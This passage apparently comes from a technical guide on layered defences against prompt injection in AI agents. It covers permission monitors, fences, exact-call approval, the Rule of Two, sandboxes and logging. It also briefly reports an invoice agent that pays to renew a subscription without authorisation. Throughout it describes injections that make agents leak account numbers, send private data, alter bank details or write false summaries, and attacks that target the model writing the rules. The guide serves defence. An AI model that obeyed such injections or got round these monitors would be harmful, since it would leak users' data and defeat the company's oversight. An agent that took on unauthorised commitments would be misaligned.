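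| Recent emails, one of which contains an injection | Also allow sending email, if the injection fools the rule-writing model | Asks for approval |

Progent applies a change automatically only if

*calls allowed by the new rules ⊆ calls allowed by the old rules.*

A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Even if an injection manipulates the model that writes the rules, it can't make the solver classify a wider set of rules as a narrower one.

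The guarantee is therefore that an agent's permissions never grow without approval. The approver still has to tell whether a request for new tools comes from the to-do list or from the injection. Both arrive in an email, and the solver can determine only that either request would widen the rules.

### How Progent performed

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules. Only 6% of the changes to the rules needed approval. Shi and colleagues had the system approve all of them, to represent a careless user, so human judgement played no part in the reduction. The result depended on GPT-4o rarely requesting the tools that the injections needed, and AgentDojo's standard injections were not written to influence those requests.

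With only the starting rules, the rate was 2.5%. No injection could have altered those rules, because GPT-4o wrote them before the agent read any untrusted text. A better attack could still cause the agent to misuse the calls the rules allowed.

*APEX* (2026), which proposes a rival monitor, later retested Progent with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, treating every request for approval as refused, and reports mixed results. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 17.0% to 0.6% with almost no loss of ordinary work. On part of Agent Security Bench, it cut the rate from 59.8% to 14.3%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 88.2% to 52.9%. That benchmark adds the attacker's own tools to the agent's list, so a model that writes the rules may mistake one of them for something the task needs.

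AgentDojo's standard injections also become a weaker test of a monitor as models improve. *aiAuthZ* (2026) used 20 pairings of a banking task with an injection to test a gateway that allows payments only to known payees. Neither of the two current models tested let an attack succeed, even without the gateway. The models still issued seven calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked them.

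*Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call into the run after the first legitimate call, as though the model had already obeyed the injection. This is a better way to test a monitor, because only the monitor can then block the call. However, some of the inserted calls fail even without a defence because the data they need isn't there yet.

### Attacking the model that writes the rules

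In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack. The injection described the attacker's action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. The test covered eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups, and they repeated it three times.

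| AgentDojo group | Attack success without a defence | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under the standard attack, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that presenting the action as routine made the instruction less forceful, so the agent itself obeyed less often. If so, the weakness of the attack may explain the 2.6% as much as the strength of the defence does.

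The office tasks add nothing to the comparison, because the small model ignored those injections even without Progent. Without those tasks, the mean attack success rate is about 39% with no defence, 6% with Progent and 4% under the adaptive attack. In banking, the adaptive attack roughly doubled the success rate. This rise of 1.8 percentage points is larger than either standard deviation the researchers report (0.7 and 1.3), although they dismiss it as smaller than one standard deviation. With so few successes, it could still be due to chance.

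The study used one small model and one hand-written template, and nobody optimised the template's wording against the defence. Nasr and colleagues used that kind of optimisation to break most of the filters and trained models they tested. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers had tried several adaptive attacks on GPT-4o and recorded success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2%. The two sets of results agree, but neither shows how well Progent would withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty's team calls these results preliminary. The team works for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle.

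Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed far fewer of the Slack and office tasks with this protection.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Tests like these cover only the injections somebody tried. Dongol instead aims to prove what a monitor guarantees for every possible wording. The proofs compare the agent with a *reference agent*, which follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is *relatively secure* if every leak it has would also occur in the reference agent.

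A leak here means that the attacker can tell two possible secrets apart. He sends the same text in two runs that differ only in the user's private data, and what he receives is different. The agent is relatively secure if

*whenever an injection lets the attacker tell two secrets apart, some text of his would also let him tell them apart in the reference agent.*

Suppose Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who emails a meeting request. An attacker could get the calendar with an injection, but he could also get it by asking for a meeting. Under the definition, this leak is not a failure, because Alice's instructions allow it. If an injection also makes the assistant send a password reset code, that is a failure, because a meeting request alone would not have produced the code.

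The definition is sometimes too permissive. For example, an agent might tell callers whether they have guessed a four-digit PIN correctly. If an attacker knows the PIN is one of two candidates, guessing one reveals which is right, so the reference agent already lets the attacker distinguish every pair of PINs. An injection that reveals the whole PIN at once would therefore count as secure, although guessing it might take thousands of attempts. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules out such cases.

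### The leaky and fenced summarisers

In the main example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, then reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task doesn't need. The email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page on his site, with the account number in the URL.

The cure is a *fence*, a monitor rule that withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted content. (It has nothing to do with the signed tags in Peh's Prompt Fencing.)

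| Step | Leaky summariser | Fenced summariser |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the account number | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent reads the email | The web tool stays available | The monitor withdraws the web tool |
| The model obeys the injection | The attacker receives the account number | The monitor refuses the request |
| The agent shows Alice a summary | Allowed | Allowed |

The reference agent never fetches a page, so the attacker learns nothing from it, no matter what he writes. The leaky summariser fails the comparison because it sends him a different web address for each account number. The model in the fenced summariser is just as susceptible to injection, but the attacker receives nothing from it.

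The fence has to be in place before the agent reads any untrusted text, because the model may obey at any moment afterwards. Dongol compares three plans for an agent that can send messages:

| Order of steps | What an injection can leak |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, withdraw the sending tool | The secret, before the tool goes |
| Read the email, withdraw the sending tool, read a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
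| Withdraw the sending tool, read the email | Nothing |

Under the second plan, the agent doesn't read the new secret until it has lost the tool, but it may remember something private from an earlier session. After the agent reads the email, an injection can make it send that information before it loses the tool.

### The fence theorem

The general result covers every plan and every wording of an injection:

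*If the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call at the first untrusted read, and never gives those tools back, the agent is relatively secure.*

The agent differs from the reference agent only in the extra calls that injections cause. The monitor refuses each of those calls without the attacker noticing. In the proof, the reference agent waits during each refusal and the two agents then continue in step, so the attacker sees the same messages from both. The proof also holds under the stricter version of the definition.

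The theorem has several conditions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the model cannot skip or change the plan's steps.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker cannot see refusals.
- Each injection asks for a single tool call.
- The timing of the model's obedience does not depend on the user's secrets or on the monitor's answers.
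- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages he receives, but not when each step happens.

For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must also not go on obeying injections forever without returning to the plan.

An injection that runs a longer program could get around the fence by overwriting a value that the plan later sends, unless a sandbox discards the program's changes. The theorem also doesn't cover tools such as a search engine run by the attacker, who could read each query and tailor the reply to it.

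The first condition excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The original accounts assistant is one of these, so the company would have to give it a fixed plan for each task before the theorem could apply.

A monitor that refuses everything also counts as secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and sends nothing either. Evaluators therefore have to measure separately whether the agent can still do its work. Dongol models the GitHub attack and proves that withdrawing the pull-request tool when the agent reads the first issue would have stopped the leak. That rule would also stop the agent from proposing a fix for a genuine bug.

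An agent can fail the comparison after losing a tool, even though it looks safer without it. Suppose an agent's plan emails a report to the attacker by design, and an injection also makes the agent request a web address containing the report. The agent is relatively secure because the attacker gets the report anyway. If the company withdraws only the email tool, the reference agent no longer sends the report, so the web request becomes a new leak.

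Relative security also covers only leaks. If an injection makes the accounts assistant replace a supplier's bank details without revealing a secret, the definition doesn't cover it.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

A rule can stop the accounts assistant from replying to an invoice after reading it. The assistant can still send the reply if a clerk is allowed to approve it, but the protection then depends on what the clerk approves.

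In the simplest arrangement, the clerk approves the next use of the email tool. Dongol shows how this can fail in a loop where an agent reads an email and Alice approves a reply. Before the reply is sent, the model follows an injected instruction and sends out Alice's private data instead. The monitor allows this because Alice approved one message without fixing its contents. It then blocks her intended reply because the attacker's message used up the approval, much as in Budget Race.

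If Alice approves the exact recipient and text, the monitor can refuse any call that differs. An injection can then only cause the approved reply to be sent early. This still leaks a little information to an attacker who can time messages precisely. If an injection is meant to make the model send a message containing a secret, and the secret is identical to the approved reply, the message goes out one step sooner than it otherwise would, so the attacker learns that the two match. Dongol proves that when the attacker sees only the content and order of messages, approving exact calls is secure against every injection that requests a message, provided the model eventually stops obeying it.

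Existing permission systems mostly grant permission for broad types of operation. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues criticise OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program access to another, for this reason. For example, a user who asks for a transfer of $100 to Bob has to grant permission to make transfers in general. They propose treating the user's request as permission for only the specific operations it implies. The user would not have to give a separate approval, but the system would have to interpret the request correctly.

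An exact approval also helps only if the person understands the call. A clerk who sees a payment to an eight-digit account number may not know whose account it is. The monitor should look the number up in the company's records and show the clerk the result, because a description written by the model could repeat false information from the attacker.

### Approval fatigue

People may stop reading approval requests if they receive too many. If the accounts assistant sends 60 emails a day and the clerk must approve each one, the clerk will see about 15,000 requests in a working year, of which perhaps only one will be hostile. Narisetty and colleagues warn that asking people to endorse actions causes this *approval fatigue* and lets attackers target human judgement, but they don't measure either effect. Invariant Labs also says that many people switch to approving everything, but gives no figures.

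Fixed rules can reduce approval requests by deciding most calls in advance. Progent's 6% is encouraging, but it is a share of rule changes on a benchmark and doesn't measure how often a clerk would be interrupted. Progent also lets users approve expansions automatically for chosen tools, such as those that read only trusted local data.

A sandbox can further reduce approval requests. If an agent edits copies of files in an environment with no route out, the user doesn't need to approve each command, because a harmful one can damage only the copies. The user can review the finished files before they replace the originals. This suits programming better than accounts work, where the assistant's main job is to send messages and update records outside the sandbox.

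### Harm inside an authorised action

Even if the rules are right and the clerk has authorised the exact kind of action the assistant takes, an attacker may still control what goes into that action. *APEX* separates this case from two others that its monitor is designed to stop.

| Kind of harm | Example in the accounts department | Covered by APEX |
|---|---|---|
| The user didn't authorise the action or its arguments | The assistant emails the supplier list to a stranger | Yes |
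| The user authorised the action, but it uses information from the wrong place | A payment report includes bank details from invoices the clerk didn't select | Yes, where the monitor can plant a decoy |
| The user authorised both the action and its source | The assistant answers a supplier from an email thread that the supplier has filled with false statements | No |

For the first kind, APEX turns the user's request into a *contract* before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and states where each argument must come from. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice that is due first, the contract might require the amount to come from that invoice and the account number from the company's records. APEX works out the permitted values from its log of earlier tool calls and blocks any payment that doesn't match. If several values fit the request,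 a language model chooses among them, so that step again depends on a model's judgement.

For the second kind, APEX plants decoys. It might add a false invoice that the clerk's criteria would exclude, with a unique code as its account number. If that code appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information the task didn't call for. APEX omits the decoy when it can't find a place where it won't disrupt legitimate work.

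In tests by APEX's developers, no attacks succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and one in 180 succeeded on the sixth. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks with APEX and 88.7% without it. Adaptive attacks on a subset of Agent Security Bench raised the success rate against an undefended agent from 41% to 86%, but none succeeded against APEX.

*APEX* explicitly excludes the third kind of harm, so these results don't cover it. Suppose a supplier falsely writes in an email thread that the company has agreed to a 10% price rise. The clerk asks the assistant to reply using the information in the thread, and the assistant confirms the rise. The assistant has used the right tool, recipient and source, but the company has now accepted a false claim in writing. Preventing this requires a rule about the reply's content, such as a ban on confirming prices that differ from the signed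 contract. APEX also cannot fully express a request to carry out whatever an email's to-do list says. Progent handles such requests by asking for approval along the way.

An injection can do similar harm without any tool call. If it makes the assistant report in a summary that an invoice matches the order when it doesn't, the clerk may approve the payment. The monitor has no tool call to refuse, because the clerk makes the payment. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions do not address misleading summaries, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on text output from Progent's scope.

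Ordinary code can limit this damage by comparing the totals, as in the VAT query, and showing the clerk the result beside the summary. The company can also have the model summarise each invoice in a separate session, so that a hostile supplier can falsify only the summary of its own invoice.

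## How the layers are combined

Every protection described so far leaves the accounts assistant open to some attack, so the company has to combine several. Two design rules help it choose. Both start from what the agent can do, so the company can apply them without predicting how an attacker will word an injection.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker needs the untrusted content to deliver the injection, the private data as something to steal and the external channel to send it out. If the agent lacks any one of the three, the theft fails, however persuasive the injection's wording.

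A single tool can expose a model to untrusted content, give it access to private data and let it send that data out. An email tool does all three because it reads messages that anyone can send, searches private mail and sends replies. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route for sending data out. Vendors can't do this for users who combine tools from different makers, as MCP encourages.

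The accounts assistant has the whole trifecta, because it reads suppliers' invoices, looks up company records, sends email and fetches web pages. But the trifecta covers only data theft. An injection that made the assistant replace a supplier's bank details would not need to send any data out of the company.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case too. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

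- **A.** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B.** It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change something outside itself or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, without restarting from an empty context window, the rule requires a person or another reliable check to approve what the agent does. Meta based the rule partly on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

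The assistant breaks the rule as it stands, but the company can split its work into sessions with different tools.

| Task | A | B | C | What the company must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the day's invoices for the clerk | Yes | Yes | No | Remove the email and web tools |
| Send payment reminders | No | Yes | Yes | Start a new session and hide any text that suppliers wrote |
| Query the VAT on an invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Have the clerk approve the exact message |
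| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | Yes | Yes | Have the clerk confirm the details with the supplier and approve the change |

Taking away the supplier records would not remove B, because the assistant could still search a shared inbox that contains other suppliers' prices and account numbers. Removing B would require giving the assistant one invoice at a time and no access to the rest of the mail.

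### Objections to the Rule of Two

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with A and C can do harm without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without B could therefore change things only in places such as a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

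Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because developers have to decide which systems count as sensitive. For example, an agent that reads customers' comments and updates the company's public website has A and C. If an injection could make it publish false payment instructions, the website is a sensitive system, so the agent also has B.

The rule is also looser than "at most two" suggests. In Meta's example, an email agent with A and B keeps a restricted form of C, because it can still send messages to trusted recipients, or to anyone once a person has checked the draft. In the accounts department, the trusted recipients would include the supplier who wrote the hostile invoice, so the company would still need to control what the messages contain.

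Memory can carry an injection from one session to the next. Suppose the assistant saves a note while reading an invoice, then opens the note in a session meant for payment reminders. The second session now has all three properties, even though nobody gave it an invoice. The company has to treat such notes as untrusted input.

Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access after losing its ability to communicate. Like Dongol's fence, this switch is one-way, and it is safe only if the agent also loses the ability to change those internal systems.

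Meta accepts that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for instance when a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't prevent false statements in the agent's replies. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available while there is no reliable defence against injection.

### Three layers that each miss 10%

When one layer is unreliable, developers often add more. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. More generally,

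*share that gets past all three = share that gets past the first × share of those that gets past the second × share of those that gets past the third.*

The result depends on how well each layer handles the attacks that beat the ones before it.

| Share of remaining attacks that the second and third layers each miss | Share that gets past all three |
|---|---|
| 10%, as when failures are independent | 0.1% |
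| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100%, because the same attacks beat every layer | 10% |

Testing each layer separately won't show which row applies. Suppose 50 attacks in 1,000 are disguised well enough to beat all three layers, and each layer also misses 50 of the other 950 at random. Each layer then misses 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Together they let through the 50 disguised attacks and almost none of the others, about 50 times as many as if their misses were independent. To measure how many attacks get past every layer, the company has to run the same attacks against the whole system.

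*Agentic Security* (2026), which covers AI agents that test other systems for security flaws, makes the same point about using several scorers to check a finding. Each scorer that adds a real check multiplies the evidence, but correlation between the scorers removes the gain.

An attacker who knows the layers will also look for attacks that get past all of them. Each step of the EchoLeak attack, for example, was designed to get past the check it would meet. Writing about OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison worried that "defense in depth" could create a false sense of security, because if the layers only make an attack harder, someone will eventually get through.

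That objection is strong against stacking filters that all estimate whether text is hostile, but weaker against a layer such as an outbound allowlist, which removes some routes completely. A classifier can then reduce how often attacks succeed on the routes that remain.

### Which layers fail together

Layers tend to fail together when they rely on the same fact or judgement.

| Pair | What both rely on | Attack that can defeat both |
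|---|---|---|
| Trained model and injection classifier | Recognising hostile wording | A request that reads like normal business |
| Permission check and outbound allowlist | Whether the company permits the action or destination | Emailing the supplier list through the company's mail server |
| Data labels and fence | Knowing which text is untrusted | An injection in a supplier's trading name that the company labelled as trusted |
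| Invoice summary and clerk's approval | The model's account of the invoice | A false summary |

The second pair explains why adding more conventional checks does so little to protect the company against this attack. Authentication, schema validation, rate limits and network rules each miss the email with the supplier list every time, so all four together miss it too.

Checks of this kind can fail together without an attacker. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay to renew it. The vendor and amount are within the rules, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

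A classifier and an outbound allowlist fail for different reasons. Wording that fools the classifier doesn't add a domain to the list, so the attacker also needs a listed service that will deliver the data to him. A sandbox and a clerk's approval also differ, since the sandbox restricts what a program can reach, while the approval depends on a person understanding a message. An attacker can still defeat both layers in such a pair, but he has to solve a separate problem for each.

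### Four layers at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a layered design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software for building agents, and use Anthropic's Claude as the model.

1. **Kernel isolation.** A program called gVisor intercepts each agent's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A hostile command should therefore be unable to reach the host machine or another agent's files.
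2. **Credential proxy.** A separate program adds the keys to outgoing requests.
3. **Egress policy.** Each type of agent has its own allowlist of outside services.
4. **Prompt integrity.** The software attaches the sender's identity, the channel and the time to each message, and marks quoted text and tool output as untrusted. Five standing rules tell the model, among other things, never to treat quoted text as commands.

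Maiti calls the fourth layer the most brittle. The other three are outside the model, where no wording can change them, while the fourth works only if the model follows instructions about how to read its input. Those instructions are also in a file that OpenClaw agents can edit, so one successful injection could delete them unless the company locks the file.

The paper's abstract describes all four layers as deployed, but a later section calls the full design the "current migration target". In the latest version of the company's machines, from March 2026, keys were still in files and there was no gVisor sandbox. The company filtered DNS lookups but had no per-agent allowlists. But all nine agents had the anti-injection rules. The company was therefore relying on part of the layer Maiti trusts least, while the stronger layers were mostly not yet in place.

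Maiti also reports results from a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps, from the first unprotected machine to the security audit, cover only 36 days. The audit found four serious problems: twelve keys in one agent's settings file, two configuration files that other users of the machine could read, and another exposed key. The company fixed them the same day. Six of the nine machines had only minor problems or none.

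These findings show that a company can easily leave an agent's keys exposed, which is a good reason to use a credential proxy. They don't show how well the four layers resist injection. Maiti says marking untrusted text reduced obedience to it in testing, but gives no figures.

The broader claim of protection comes from comparing the design, on paper, with eleven case studies by Natalie Shapira and colleagues. Maiti claims coverage of all eleven cases in the abstract and nine in the conclusion, but the paper's table supports eight. Of the other three, one is partly covered, one is out of scope, and one is an example of agents helping each other, which needs no defence.

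Even after the migration, the allowlists would leave some routes open because they include GitHub and Telegram, where an attacker can also have an account. Checking the account as well as the domain, as Anthropic began doing after the Files API attack, would narrow that gap.

The auditor is itself an OpenClaw agent and can log in to all nine machines. Maiti recognises that this makes it the most valuable target and suggests that future designs might use ordinary scanners instead. An ordinary scanner seems clearly better for finding keys in files, because it doesn't use a language model, which might follow instructions in the files.

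### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a more limited design that focuses on stopping data from leaving the system. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In terms of the Rule of Two, Lockdown Mode keeps A and B and restricts C.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting disables agent mode and Deep Research, the tool that ShadowLeak exploited. It also stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web or downloading files for analysis.

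The model can still read and obey an injection. For example, an instruction in an uploaded invoice might produce a false summary, but the model has fewer ways to send the invoice to someone else. Unlike the prompt layer in Maiti's design, these restrictions don't depend on how the model interprets the text.

The main gap is in connected apps. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically switch off every app. OpenAI advises against allowing actions whose results an attacker might see, but administrators decide which to allow. Allowing a tool that emails suppliers would reopen a route for leaking data. Lockdown Mode also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of leaks but does not guarantee that none will occur.

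### Chrome's limits on websites

A browser agent that shops or fills in forms can't work from stored pages. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits the agent to websites relevant to its task. The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The agent can then compare recipes on one site and fill a basket on another without opening the user's bank site. The first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent may click and type.

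Chrome's list can be narrower than Maiti's because it changes with each task, but a model helps decide which sites belong on it. Google protects that decision by keeping web content away from the model. A similar model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. Parker says web pages can't poison the critic directly. They might still influence it indirectly, because the planning model that proposes the actions has processed them.

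Chrome also asks the user before visiting certain sensitive sites and tries to pause before a purchase, payment or message. Google tests the layers with automatically generated attacks, but Parker gives no success rates. The design sensibly combines fixed limits with model judgements, though its value depends on how often those judgements fail.

### What each layer leaves open

| Layer | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Remaining gap |
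|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can't use access its account lacks | The account has only what the task needs | Misuse of permitted access |
| Schema with narrow types | A field holds only permitted values | No free text reaches the acting model another way | False or harmful values |
| Quota | The agent can't exceed a set number of calls | Every route counts towards the total | Harm within the allowance |
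| Credential proxy | The agent never holds the key | The agent can't read the proxy's memory or files | Harmful requests to which the proxy adds the key |
| Outbound allowlist | The agent can't connect to an unlisted destination | All traffic, including DNS, passes through the proxy | Listed services that the attacker uses or that forward data |
| Sandbox | Commands can't affect anything outside | The sandbox has no exploitable flaw | Anything the company lets in or out |
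| Training, marking and classifiers | Nothing for every wording | Real attacks resemble the tested ones | New or better-disguised attacks |
| Fixed plan and data labels | Untrusted text can't add steps, and data reach only permitted readers | The labels and policies are correct | False content within a permitted step |
| Monitor with a fence | The agent can't use withdrawn tools | Every tool call passes through the monitor | Harm through the remaining tools |
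| Approval of exact calls | Only the approved call can run | The person reads and understands it | Mistakes and fatigue |
| Logging | Nothing in advance | Someone reads the records, and the agent can't change them | Harm done before anyone responds |

### Logs and failed tool calls

David C advises companies to log enough to recognise suspicious behaviour, possibly including everything the model reads and writes as well as its tool calls. He highlights failed calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an injection.

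Suppose the assistant opens an invoice and then tries to contact an unfamiliar website, but the proxy refuses the connection. If someone investigates, the company can isolate the invoice and check the supplier's other messages before the attacker sends an improved version. The company gets no such warning if the attacker has practised on his own copy of the assistant and succeeds with his first invoice.

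OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the task, which agent carried it out, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals or refusals, and the result. It also advises companies to minimise or redact sensitive content. A full record helps an investigator find the sentence that caused a call, but it duplicates every confidential invoice. Storing a reference to the invoice avoids this, provided the original is still available when someone needs it.

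Responders also need separate controls for stopping the agent and revoking its access, because ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking the token doesn't stop work already under way.

### Advice and requirements

David C wants the main protections to be deterministic, so that ordinary code enforces them, not a language model. He tells security teams to treat injection as a risk that remains whatever measures they take, and to distrust products that claim to stop it. He compares the present with the early years of SQL injection. Developers had built many websites without protection, the problem peaked around 2010, and better defaults followed a decade of breaches.

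His article is advice, as are most of the documents companies cite on the subject. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first in its list of risks for language-model applications. *Parallax* (2026) describes OWASP's separate list for agents, whose ten categories include goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privileges. Companies can use the lists to find risks they have overlooked, but the lists don't require them to adopt any defence.

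In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarized the replies that May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026). Neither document sets requirements for companies.

The European standards body ETSI goes further in its specification TS 104 223, which sets out "baseline cyber security requirements" for AI systems. David C aligned his advice with it. Such a specification is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

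Existing laws can bind a company even if they never mention agents. Maiti cites the US health-privacy rules under HIPAA, which require access controls, audit records and protection for data in transit. If an agent discloses patients' information without authorisation, the company must notify those affected within 60 days.

### What the layers cost

Each layer also blocks some legitimate work. If three layers each wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate tasks, independently, the assistant loses about 14% of those tasks. If they all refuse the same tasks, it loses only 5%. Layers that make the same mistakes therefore block less legitimate work, but they also let more attacks through.

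The delay added by each layer varies widely. Maiti estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when an agent opens a connection, which is negligible compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to reply. Reading files takes 20–40% longer with gVisor. Defences that call a model more often are slower and more expensive; Progent, for example, increases model calls fifteenfold. Waiting for a clerk to respond may take longer than any of these delays.

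Somebody also has to maintain the rules. Maiti notes that a network allowlist needs updating as services change their addresses, and that developers sometimes need temporary exceptions. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less regulated tools. If a clerk responds by pasting invoices into a personal chatbot, none of the company's layers will apply.

When a company can't accept the remaining risk, David C suggests that the task may be unsuitable for a language model. Changing suppliers' bank details is probably one such task. It is infrequent, a mistake could send a large payment to a thief, and a clerk can do it by phoning the supplier on a known number and typing in the new details. The company then doesn't have to give the assistant permission to edit them.
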